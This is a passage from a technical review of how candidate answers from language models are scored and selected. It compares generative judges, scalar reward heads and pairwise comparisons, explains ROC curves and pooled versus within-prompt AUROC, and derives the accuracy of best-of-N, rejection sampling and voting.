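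When a judge writes out its reasoning, getting a finer-grained score requires several samples. The mean of eight whole-number grades from 0 to 10 can take 81 values, an eighth of a point apart. The share of "yes" among eight yes-or-no verdicts can take only nine, and many correct candidates may tie for the top score. If each verdict on a correct candidate is independently "yes" 90% of the time, the candidate gets all eight votes 43% of the time. Averaging repeated calls reduces the judge's random errors but not the mistakes it makes every time.

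A judge can also compare candidates in pairs and score each one by its share of wins. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. A consistent judge produces no ties, but real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves the three tied among themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues repeat each comparison several times and, where the results form a cycle, discard the preferences with the least support. They also reduce the number of comparisons by comparing each candidate with a few reference answers instead of with every other candidate. Four references would reduce the 120 comparisons to 64, but each candidate's score could then take only five values.

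| Score | Possible values | Ties | Cost for 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", no reasoning | Continuous | Rare | 16 forward passes |
| Probability of "yes" after reasoning | Continuous, but bunched near 0 and 1 | Many near-ties | 16 written judgments |
| One grade from 0 to 10 | 11 | Many | 16 written judgments, or 16 short outputs without reasoning |
| Mean of 8 grades | 81 | Few | 128 written judgments |
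| Share of 8 yes-or-no votes | 9 | Many, mostly at the ends | 128 written judgments |
| Share of wins against all rivals | 16 | None if the judge is consistent | 120 written comparisons |

Like Bradley–Terry scores, win shares are relative, so a pipeline can't use a threshold on them to reject a whole batch.

### Judges and heads at equal compute

Compute used for judging could instead generate more candidates, so a fair comparison has to fix the total compute. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using the thirty problems of the 2025 AIME. They generated solutions with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared two scorers. One was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a small head, which they trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on right and wrong solutions. The other was Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter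 generative verifier.

Generating 32 candidate solutions for a problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations on average. Scoring them with the head added 2%. Having Heimdall check each one once took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 76 times as many as scoring with the head and about 1.5 times as many as generating the solutions.

Used alone, the small scorer did worse than majority voting, which needs no scorer. Returning the highest-scoring of 32 candidates gave a correct answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for voting. Combining the scorer with voting worked better. Adding up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer, and returning the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%, and a variant that penalises rare answers gave 69.1%. Heimdall's verdicts also went through a rule that takes account of how many candidates agree, so the comparison was between two kinds of scorer,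 both combined with voting.

At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the head was ahead by 2.5 percentage points, and at half that budget by 6.1 points. Heimdall did best with two checks per candidate, and it overtook the head at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. By the averages above, that budget covers about 34 candidates scored by the head, or eight or nine candidates checked twice each by Heimdall. Below that budget, generating more candidates helps more than checking each one carefully, because it raises coverage. Coverage then levels off, and careful checking becomes more useful. With one check per candidate, Heimdall didn't catch up even at 128 candidates.

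Montgomery and colleagues highlight a larger advantage of 15.3 points, which they get by measuring time on a single graphics processor instead of counting operations. That advantage applies at 13.8 minutes per problem. At 15.7 minutes it was 2.8 points, so the larger figure holds only for a narrow range of times.

The 76-fold difference in compute also overstates how much compute writing out a judgment adds, because Heimdall is about 21 times the size of the other scorer. If compute grows in proportion to size, a head on a model as large as Heimdall would need between a quarter and a third of the operations of one written check. The head would still be much faster, since it reads all the tokens at once. The experiment therefore supports small heads over large judges at modest compute budgets, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing.

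### Does writing make a better scorer?

To isolate the effect of the method, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a generative one from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred answer of a pair on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it lost most of this lead when they used each model's scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. For that training, they based the generative model's score on the probability it assigned to a candidate answer being better than a reference answer.

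They argue that the generative model learned to compare answers, while the training method needed a number that reflects how much better one answer is. A token probability is a poor substitute because it collapses after written reasoning. It also measures the judge's confidence, which can be high even when one answer is only slightly better. When they replaced probabilities with scores from rankings, the trained chatbot's result on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 35.8% to 41.3%. So at least part of the problem was in how they read the score and not in the judgment.

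However, the two reward models did not learn from exactly the same information. The preference data included human annotators' explanations, which the generative model could learn to imitate but a scalar head could not use. The generative model was also given both answers at once. These are advantages of a judge, but because of them the experiment doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

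A larger comparison is less favourable to judges. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) presents a judge that lists the differences between two answers, sets aside the purely stylistic ones, turns the rest into criteria and applies them. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% over two preference benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for ArmoRM, a scalar reward model from 2024. The seven other generative reward models in the paper's table all scored below ArmoRM, averaging between 72.2% and 78.3%. The scalar models in the table are old, and a recent one such as Skywork-Reward-V2 would probably have done better. Judges did much better in mathematics, where the best judge picked the right answer in 86.4% of RM-Bench's comparisons and the best scalar model in 71.4%. This would make sense if writing helps judges by letting them work through a problem.

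Among scorers that generate no text, the evidence favours a trained head over token probabilities. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) added a head to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question, such as whether an answer is correct. They compared the head with the same Qwen model's token probabilities on the same prompts. On answers to questions in mathematics, science, code and instruction following, the head ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the token probabilities. Both methods needed one forward pass per prompt and averaged over two orders of the options.

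Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built this model. The head had extra training in making decisions that the plain Qwen model lacked. The result suggests that such training helps, but doesn't show how the head would compare with a judge that reasons at length. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters also reached 71%. It was at a disadvantage because the test had one answer per question, so its scores had to be comparable across prompts, and preference training doesn't ensure that. On two sets of preference comparisons, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, the Skywork model's scores gave more accurate probabilities than either of the others.

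### What frontier developers use

Some developers of frontier models have switched to judges, at least for training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of the same name, describes dropping scalar reward models in the last phase of training. Rules and test cases still score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, DeepSeek wrote *rubrics* (lists of criteria for a good answer) and used a generative reward model to apply them. The same network generates answers and judges them, and reinforcement learning improves both abilities. According to the report, this arrangement gives robust scores and needs few human annotations. It presumably also has a drawback, since a model that has learned something false may include it in an answer and then approve it when judging.

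Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has moved towards comparisons. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its Kimi K2 model judged its own answers in pairs against a rubric. For Kimi K3, they report, an agent writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates through a tournament of binary comparisons. A knockout tournament among sixteen candidates takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120. The knockout is enough to choose a winner, but it ranks the other candidates only coarsely because eight of them are eliminated together in the first round.

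*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of similar criteria in the technical reports on GLM-5 and Qwen3. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity and consistency over long dialogues, which no script could check. The survey warns that developers often document these practices only in part. All the models it names are Chinese, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. The reports are good evidence that judges are practical at scale, but weaker evidence that their scores would work as probabilities or thresholds. They also describe judges used in training, where a developer can spend a lot on each score because the improvement in the model lasts.

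### When experts disagree about quality

Rubrics work best when people can agree on what a good answer contains. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on proposals for AI safety research, which are harder to grade. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, and ten researchers graded them. Four researchers graded each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their grades.

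At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside the discussion only 53% of the time, close to chance. Keeping only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion raised agreement to 68%. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, each with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and estimated agreement on these is 77%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. The others ranged down to 41%, and all of them were within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Fable 5 did better when it wrote more, rising from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. When it instead graded one proposal at a time from 1 to 5, with two decimal places, it reached 58% at the maximum, so using a scalar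 score reduced its agreement only slightly. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. By subtraction, it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. A pipeline needs a scorer for this second kind of choice, between candidates for the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The sample is small, but the error is plausible for models that have learned above all to follow instructions.

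General ability did not predict the results well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general agent benchmarks.

This doesn't prove that the models are poor judges of research, because the researchers' preferences are only guesses about which projects would succeed. A proposal the researchers marked down might still have led to a useful result.

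### Choosing a scorer

For short problems with many candidates, a trained head is usually the better choice, and the developer should combine it with voting wherever final answers can be matched. If the pipeline also has to reject candidates, the developer should train the head with cross-entropy. A developer without labelled answers can start with the "yes" probability of a strong general model, which also takes one forward pass, and train a head once there are labels.

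Written judgments are easier to justify when the candidates take many tokens to generate. Heimdall's checks were hard to justify because they used one and a half times as many tokens as the solutions they checked. If an agent has used a million tokens on a piece of software, a judgment of 15,000 tokens adds only 1.5% to the number of tokens written, though the judge may also have to read a lot of code. Language model judges also suit tasks where checking requires reasoning, as in mathematics, or where the criteria change with each prompt and a developer would otherwise have to collect new labels. Pairwise comparisons work best for picking a winner among a handful of candidates, but separate grades are necessary when all the candidates might be bad.

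For work like research proposals, more reasoning doesn't yet make a judge's scores dependable. Fable 5 needed maximum reasoning effort to reach 60%, and several other strong models didn't consistently improve with more reasoning. Developers can still use a judge to find misread instructions or missing parts in such work, but experts in the field should choose between two competent proposals, preferably after discussing them.

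## The ROC curve and how well scores separate right from wrong

A scorer with continuous scores has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) at each threshold. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic, a term from radar engineering) plots all of these pairs. Suppose a generator writes seven candidates for one prompt. The three correct ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four wrong ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold above 0.9, the pipeline accepts nothing, and as the threshold drops, it accepts one more candidate at a time.

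| Lowest score accepted | Newly accepted candidate | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | 1/3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 0.7 | correct | 2/3 | 1/4 | 67% |
| 0.4 | correct | 1 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 0.3 | wrong | 1 | 1/2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | wrong | 1 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | wrong | 1 | 1 | 43% |

With TPR on the vertical axis and FPR on the horizontal, these points form a staircase from the bottom left to the top right. Each correct candidate moves the curve up by a third, and each wrong one moves it right by a quarter. A perfect scorer's curve goes straight up and then straight across. If the scores have nothing to do with correctness, the curve stays near the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

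The *AUROC* is the area under this curve. Each rightward step corresponds to one wrong candidate, and its height is the share of correct candidates that outscore that candidate. The share is one third for the wrong candidate at 0.8 and 1 for the other three, so the area is ¼ × (⅓ + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.83. Three correct and four wrong candidates also make 12 pairs, and the correct candidate scores higher in 10 of them, which is again 0.83. The AUROC is therefore the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

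A judge that outputs only yes or no has a single point on the ROC plot between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has an area of 0.90.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or applying the sigmoid keeps that order, so the ROC curve stays the same. A verifier whose probabilities all lie between 0.90 and 0.91 can have an AUROC of 1, even though those numbers should not be read as probabilities. The transformation has to be strictly increasing and the same for every candidate. Rounding to whole grades fails the first condition because it creates ties, and the free constant in Bradley–Terry scores fails the second because it can differ from prompt to prompt.

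### What the shape of the curve adds

The slope of the curve at a given score is the share of correct candidates with about that score, divided by the share of wrong candidates with about that score. If a higher score always means a better chance of being correct, the slope never rises from left to right, so the curve is *concave*, with no dents.

The seven-candidate curve has a dent because the candidate at 0.8 is wrong while those at 0.7 and 0.4 are correct. A pipeline could avoid the dent by choosing at random, with equal probability, between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.4. On average, this would accept two thirds of the correct candidates and an eighth of the wrong ones, whereas a threshold of 0.7 accepts two thirds of the correct candidates and a quarter of the wrong ones. With seven candidates, a dent could easily be due to chance. With thousands, it would mean that higher-scoring answers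 are worse over some range of scores, as might happen if a reward model gave its highest scores to long, confident mistakes.

The odds that a candidate with the very highest scores is correct equal the odds before scoring times the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. If the curve is concave and this slope is 9, no threshold can raise precision above 79% when base accuracy is 30%. Precision can approach 100% only if the curve starts out vertical.

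Two scorers can have the same AUROC but be useful for different purposes. Suppose scorer A ranks 60% of the correct answers above every wrong answer, but scores the other 40% no differently from the wrong ones. Scorer B ranks 60% of the wrong answers below every correct answer, but scores the rest no differently from the correct ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. At a base accuracy of 0.3, the answers A scores highest are all correct, while B's precision never exceeds 52% at any threshold. B is still better for filtering out obvious failures before a more expensive check, because it can discard 60% of the wrong answers without losing a correct one. Keeping every correct answer with A would require accepting all the wrong ones too.

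*ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that the accuracy of best-of-N and rejection sampling depends on the shape of the whole ROC curve. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model for software agents, argues that picking good top candidates is not enough to show that a scorer is good, particularly for reinforcement learning, where the scores of all the other candidates matter too.

### Pooled and within-prompt AUROC

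Many papers pool the candidates for all prompts into one ROC curve. That curve reflects both how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and how well they separate easy prompts from hard ones.

For example, an easy prompt has nine correct candidates and one wrong one, all scoring 0.9, and a hard prompt has one correct candidate and nine wrong ones, all scoring 0.1. Within each prompt, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the scores don't help choose an answer. Pooling the prompts gives 10 correct and 10 wrong candidates, or 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a correct answer to the easy prompt scores higher than a wrong answer to the hard one. Another 18 are ties within a prompt, which count as half each and add 9. In the last pair, the correct answer to the hard prompt scores lower than the wrong answer to the easy one, which adds nothing, so the pooled AUROC is 90/100, or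 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same prompt. It is 0.18 in the example and shrinks quickly as the number of prompts grows. If a test set has only one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero. That was so in Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison of a trained head with token probabilities, which therefore doesn't directly measure how well either method would choose among several answers to one question.

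Pooling can also make a good scorer look bad. Suppose a second scorer gives the easy prompt's correct answers 0.6 and its wrong answer 0.5, and gives the hard prompt's correct answer 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8. It ranks perfectly within both prompts, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.19, because the wrong answers to the hard prompt outscore nearly all the correct ones. The Bradley–Terry loss does not prevent such offsets between prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) similarly warns that when a test set combines several kinds of question, the method with the higher pooled AUROC can be the worse one on every kind. It compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

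The measured gaps vary widely. Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's hidden states after the first four tokens of a solution to predict whether the solution will be correct. The method's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but it did no better than chance when comparing solutions to the same problem. On a separate collection of 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a proxy for problem difficulty that ignored the solution reached an AUROC of 0.873. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found much the same for predictors that use the first few turns of an agent's work.

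A small part of a solution unsurprisingly reveals little about its outcome, and finished answers contain more evidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scored complete reasoning traces by how certain the generator was of its own tokens. One such score, the logit gap, was somewhat better than chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Iyengar examined a language model that estimates the probability that a proposed repair is right, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The data covered 492 issues, with 22 attempts at each by the same 32-billion-parameter agent.

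| Score | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a prompt or task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states after four tokens of a maths solution | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Early turns of an agent's work | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit gap over a reasoning trace | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Language model reading a finished software repair | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The software verifier loses only four points, so most of its pooled AUROC reflects an ability to compare repairs. The four-point gap arises because an issue's average score correlates with the share of attempts that solve it (r = 0.59), which helps the verifier in comparisons across issues but not within one.

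Only the within-prompt figure matters when choosing among candidates for one prompt. The pooled figure helps when a pipeline applies one threshold to many prompts and can decline to answer some. In the first example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts all ten answers to the easy prompt and none to the hard one. This raises precision from 50% to 90%, even though the scorer can't compare two answers to the same prompt.

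A within-prompt AUROC also depends on how the evaluator averages over prompts. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* weights each question by its number of correct–wrong pairs, so a question with five correct and five wrong answers (25 pairs) counts nearly three times as much as one with a single correct answer and nine wrong ones (9 pairs). Weighting every question equally would make very easy and very hard questions count for more. Both methods exclude questions that the generator always or never gets right.

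### Base accuracy and precision

The ROC curve treats correct and wrong candidates separately, so changing the proportion of each doesn't move the curve if the scores within each group stay the same. Precision does depend on that proportion, which is why it fell from 79% to 32% on harder problems for the earlier example scorer (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1).

On the plot, the ratio TPR/FPR is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the operating point. Rearranging the precision formula gives the ratio that a pipeline needs for a target precision $p$ at base accuracy $\pi$:

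$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

A precision of 90% requires a TPR-to-FPR ratio of 21 at a base accuracy of 0.3 and 171 at 0.05. With a TPR of 0.9, the FPR can be at most about 4.3% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. Such low rates are hard to confirm, because a scorer that accepts none of 300 wrong answers could still have an FPR of 1%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

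*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well twelve language models could flag scientific references that were invented or had wrong details. Here a true positive is a faulty reference that the model flags. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the faulty references and 15.4% of the genuine ones. About 54% of the references in the test set were faulty, so 87% of the model's flags were right. If only 1% of the references in a batch of papers were faulty, only 6% of the flags would be right at the same rates, and a human reviewer would have to check about 18 flags to find one faulty reference.

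The same test shows that a higher TPR alone may not help. Letting GPT-5.1 look up references in databases raised the share of faulty references it caught from 84% to 97%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. The ratio of the first rate to the second stayed at 2.0, so a flag was no more trustworthy than before.

### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects error rates from 58 studies of verifiers for reinforcement learning. The table combines three of its entries with two from elsewhere, and adds the precision each pair of rates would give at two base accuracies.

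| Scorer | Test | TPR | FPR | Precision at π = 0.3 | Precision at π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | GSM8K, altered answers | 60.8% | 2.0% | 93% | 62% |
| A second reward model | GSM8K, altered answers | 67.6% | 21.6% | 57% | 14% |
| A language model verifier | MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 52% | 12% |
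| One of eight language model judges, picked at random | MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 44% | 9% |

These tests differ too much to rank the methods by their results. The rule-based checker needs a known answer to compare with. The two reward models' rates come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which set aside a fifth of the problems and made wrong answers by changing numbers in half of the correct ones. A changed number often makes a solution contradict itself, so AceMath may well accept more than 2.0% of the mistakes a generator makes on its own. AceMath rejected 39.2% of correct answers at one threshold and would reject fewer at a lower one.

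The judges' rates come from Iyengar and are for solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. The wrong solutions were real mistakes by that model, and the judges accepted half of them. Gupta and Joshi report better results for a judge that checked answers against medical rubrics. Its FPR was 10.3% and its TPR was 93.2%, close to the example scorer's rates, although its verdicts were compared with those of a panel of frontier models.

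With a single point per scorer, the areas under the ROC curve are 0.79 for AceMath, 0.75 for the language model verifier and 0.71 for the judges. The areas differ by at most 0.08, but at a base accuracy of 0.3 the precisions are 93%, 52% and 44%. A developer who has to filter answers therefore learns more from the true and false positive rates than from the area.

The last column of the table is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a scorer's rates stay the same on harder problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers in three domains and found that they accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, while how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. According to its figures, as cited by Gupta and Joshi, verifiers rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. If the example scorer's TPR fell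 to 0.51 on problems with a base accuracy of 0.05, its precision would be 21% instead of 32%. To expose such differences, *Give Up to Get More* (2026) computes a separate AUROC for problems that the generator solves less than 20% of the time. It also sets each threshold on one group of problems and measures the acceptance rates on another.

AUROC also depends on the mix of wrong answers. Because it is an average over pairs, it splits by type of mistake just as it does by prompt. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) uses this to explain why a scorer's AUROC can fall while the generator improves. Suppose a scorer always detects format errors but otherwise scores answers at random. If 80% of the wrong answers have a format error, its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90. Once the generator has learned the format and only 10% of the wrong answers have such errors, the AUROC is 0.55,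 although the scorer hasn't changed.

The broadest set of AUROCs for reward models comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested 13 models on answers from four small generators, with 32 answers per prompt. The models' average AUROCs over five benchmarks ranged from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.68. The best model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 0.79 on general knowledge but only 0.60 on graduate-level science questions. All 13 separated right from wrong answers less well for GPT-4o-mini than for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B.

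Frick and colleagues mostly kept prompts on which 10 to 90% of the answers were correct. Before pooling, they rescaled the scores so that each prompt's lowest was 0 and its highest was 1. This removes the arbitrary constant, but it also gives every prompt's top-scored answer the same score, so even a scorer that ranks perfectly within each prompt could have an area under the ROC curve below 1.

*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and much higher figure, 0.81, for a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters on answers by Qwen3 models. But the figure comes from pooling 105,840 answers to 210 questions, so nearly all the pairs compare answers to different questions, and an unknown part of the 0.81 reflects differences in question difficulty. Scorers that can see a reference answer have an easier task. Gupta and Joshi cite an AUROC of about 0.90 against human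 labels for the average probability that a model gives to the words of the reference answer. They cite 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. The questions covered general subjects, on which fixed rules do badly.

Frick and colleagues also included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judges answers by their length. On Python programming tasks its AUROC was 0.33, so longer programs were more often wrong. Reversing its scores would give 0.67, and only one of the 13 reward models scored higher on the same programs.

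## Choosing one answer from many

A pipeline that generates several candidate answers has to choose one to give the user. If it chooses by score alone, the generator's base accuracy on the prompt and the scorer's ROC curve for that prompt determine how often the chosen answer is correct. With an imperfect scorer, this success rate usually levels off well below coverage as the number of candidates grows.

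### The algorithms

*Best-of-N* draws N candidates, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random:

$$\hat y = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; r(x,y)$$

*Rejection sampling* draws and scores candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. The number of draws therefore varies, whereas best-of-N draws a fixed number of candidates and returns the highest-scoring one, however low its score.

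*Majority voting* needs no scorer. It reads the final answer from each of N candidates and returns the most common one. *Score-weighted voting* adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer $z$ and returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat z = \underset{z}{\arg\max} \sum_{i:\, z_i = z} r(x,y_i)$$

Suppose a generator writes six solutions to the coat problem, whose correct answer is £27. Three solutions add the two discounts and get £26, and one forgets the second discount and gets £30. The scores in this example are invented.

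| Draw | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £26 | 0.50 |
| 2 | £27 | 0.80 |
| 3 | £26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | £30 | 0.85 |
| 5 | £27 | 0.75 |
| 6 | £26 | 0.40 |

Best-of-6 returns £30, the answer of the highest-scoring solution. Majority voting returns £26, which has three votes. Weighted voting returns £27, because its total score of 1.55 is higher than 1.35 for £26 and 0.85 for £30. Rejection sampling with a threshold of 0.7 stops at the second draw and returns £27, but with a threshold of 0.82 it continues to the fourth draw and returns £30. Slightly different scores could change the results. For example, weighted voting would have returned £26 if the fifth solution had scored 0.50.

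Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while weighted voting also depends on their values. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the best-of-6 choice unchanged, but the weighted totals become 4.35 for £26 and 3.55 for £27, so the wrong answer wins. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves such a constant undetermined. Weighted voting and rejection sampling with one threshold for all prompts therefore work better with scores trained as probabilities.

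Some pipelines filter solutions before ranking them. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had a small language model write code to check a solution's arithmetic, then set the solution's score to 0 if it failed the check. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model choosing among its own solutions outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH problems.

### Rejection sampling and its ceiling

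On each draw, the scorer accepts a correct candidate with probability $a = \text{TPR}\cdot\pi$ and accepts any candidate, correct or not, with probability $s = a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)$. Rejection sampling returns the first accepted candidate, and earlier rejections don't affect whether that candidate is correct. The accuracy of rejection sampling is therefore the precision at the threshold, $a/s$.

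Let $C$ be the expected number of draws. The first draw always happens, and with probability $1-s$ the process starts again, so $C = 1 + (1-s)C$, which gives $C = 1/s$.

In the running example, with a base accuracy of 0.3, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, $a$ is 0.27 and $s$ is 0.34. Rejection sampling takes 2.9 draws on average and is right 79% of the time. With a perfect scorer, it would take 3.3 draws on average, because it would never stop at a wrong answer. If the base accuracy is 0.05, rejection sampling with the original scorer takes 7.1 draws on average and is right 32% of the time. On a prompt the generator never solves, rejection sampling takes ten draws on average and always returns a wrong answer.

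A real pipeline has to give up at some point. Suppose it stops after N draws and counts as a failure if the scorer has accepted nothing. The chance that all N draws fail to produce an acceptance is $(1-s)^N$, and an accepted candidate is correct with probability $a/s$, so

$$\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar proves the same formula for a pipeline that draws all N candidates at once and submits a random one of those the scorer accepts. This is equivalent to drawing one at a time because choosing an accepted candidate at random is like shuffling the batch and taking the first accepted one. Drawing one at a time uses fewer draws on average (2.4 at N = 4 in the running example), although a batch of four may finish sooner if the hardware can generate them in parallel.

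| N | Coverage | Correct answer submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% |
| Limit | 100% | 79% |

With one draw, the scorer lowers the success rate, since it rejects some correct answers and there is no second candidate to use instead. Iyengar found this with the software verifier on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. A pipeline can reduce this loss by submitting a rejected candidate when none passes. In the example, this would raise success at N = 4 from 64% to 65%.

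Which kind of error lowers accuracy more depends on N. At N = 2, the example scorer's rejections of correct answers lower accuracy by 4 percentage points, and its acceptances of wrong ones lower it by 2. At N = 16, false rejections have almost no effect, because another correct candidate will soon be drawn, while false acceptances lower accuracy by 20 points. A developer who plans to draw many candidates should therefore choose a stricter threshold than one who plans to draw two or three.

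These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and using average rates for a whole test set overestimates accuracy. If half the prompts have a base accuracy of 0.3 and the other half 0.05, the example scorer's ceilings are 79% and 32%, which average to 56%. Putting the average base accuracy of 0.175 into the formula gives 66%.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows a similar gap on GSM8K. The candidates, 32 per problem, came from a generator with about a billion parameters and a base accuracy of 21%. The verifier was a perfect one with some of its verdicts flipped. If the flips are random, flipping 10% of the verdicts gives the verifier the running example's rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The middle column below shows the ceiling the formula would give if all the problems were equally hard.

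| Verdicts flipped | Ceiling for equally hard problems | Measured with 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 77% |
| 10% | 70% | 53% |
| 30% | 38% | 29% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |

Even with perfect verdicts, accuracy reached only 77%, because the generator solved only that share of the problems at least once in 32 attempts (the coverage). Majority voting reached 46%, which was better than a verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped but worse than one with 10% flipped. A verifier that checked only the format of an answer reached 21%, no better than choosing at random.

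### How best-of-N depends on the ROC curve

Best-of-N has no threshold, so its accuracy depends on the whole curve. Dorner et al. (ICLR 2026) derive an exact formula for this accuracy. When no two scores are equal, the formula also follows from a short argument.

Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate has the highest score. Take a random wrong candidate and let $F$ be the share of wrong candidates that score above it. Since the candidate is random, $F$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of correct candidates that score above it is the height of the ROC curve at that point, $T(F)$. Any other candidate therefore scores lower with probability

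$$\psi(F) = 1 - \pi\,T(F) - (1-\pi)F$$

and all N − 1 others score lower with probability $\psi(F)^{N-1}$. Averaging over $F$ gives the chance that this wrong candidate wins. Each of the N candidates is wrong with probability $1-\pi$, and only one can win, so the total chance of failure is $N(1-\pi)$ times that average:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - N(1-\pi)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

For a perfect scorer, $T(F)$ is always 1 and the formula reduces to $1-(1-\pi)^N$, which is coverage.

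At N = 2 the integral isn't necessary. Both candidates are correct with probability $\pi^2$, and any choice succeeds. One is correct and the other wrong with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$, and the scorer then picks the correct one with a probability equal to its AUROC. So

$$\text{accuracy at } N=2 \;=\; \pi^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)\cdot\text{AUROC}$$

For a given prompt, scorers with the same AUROC are equally good at choosing between two candidates, but they can differ greatly at choosing among three or more.

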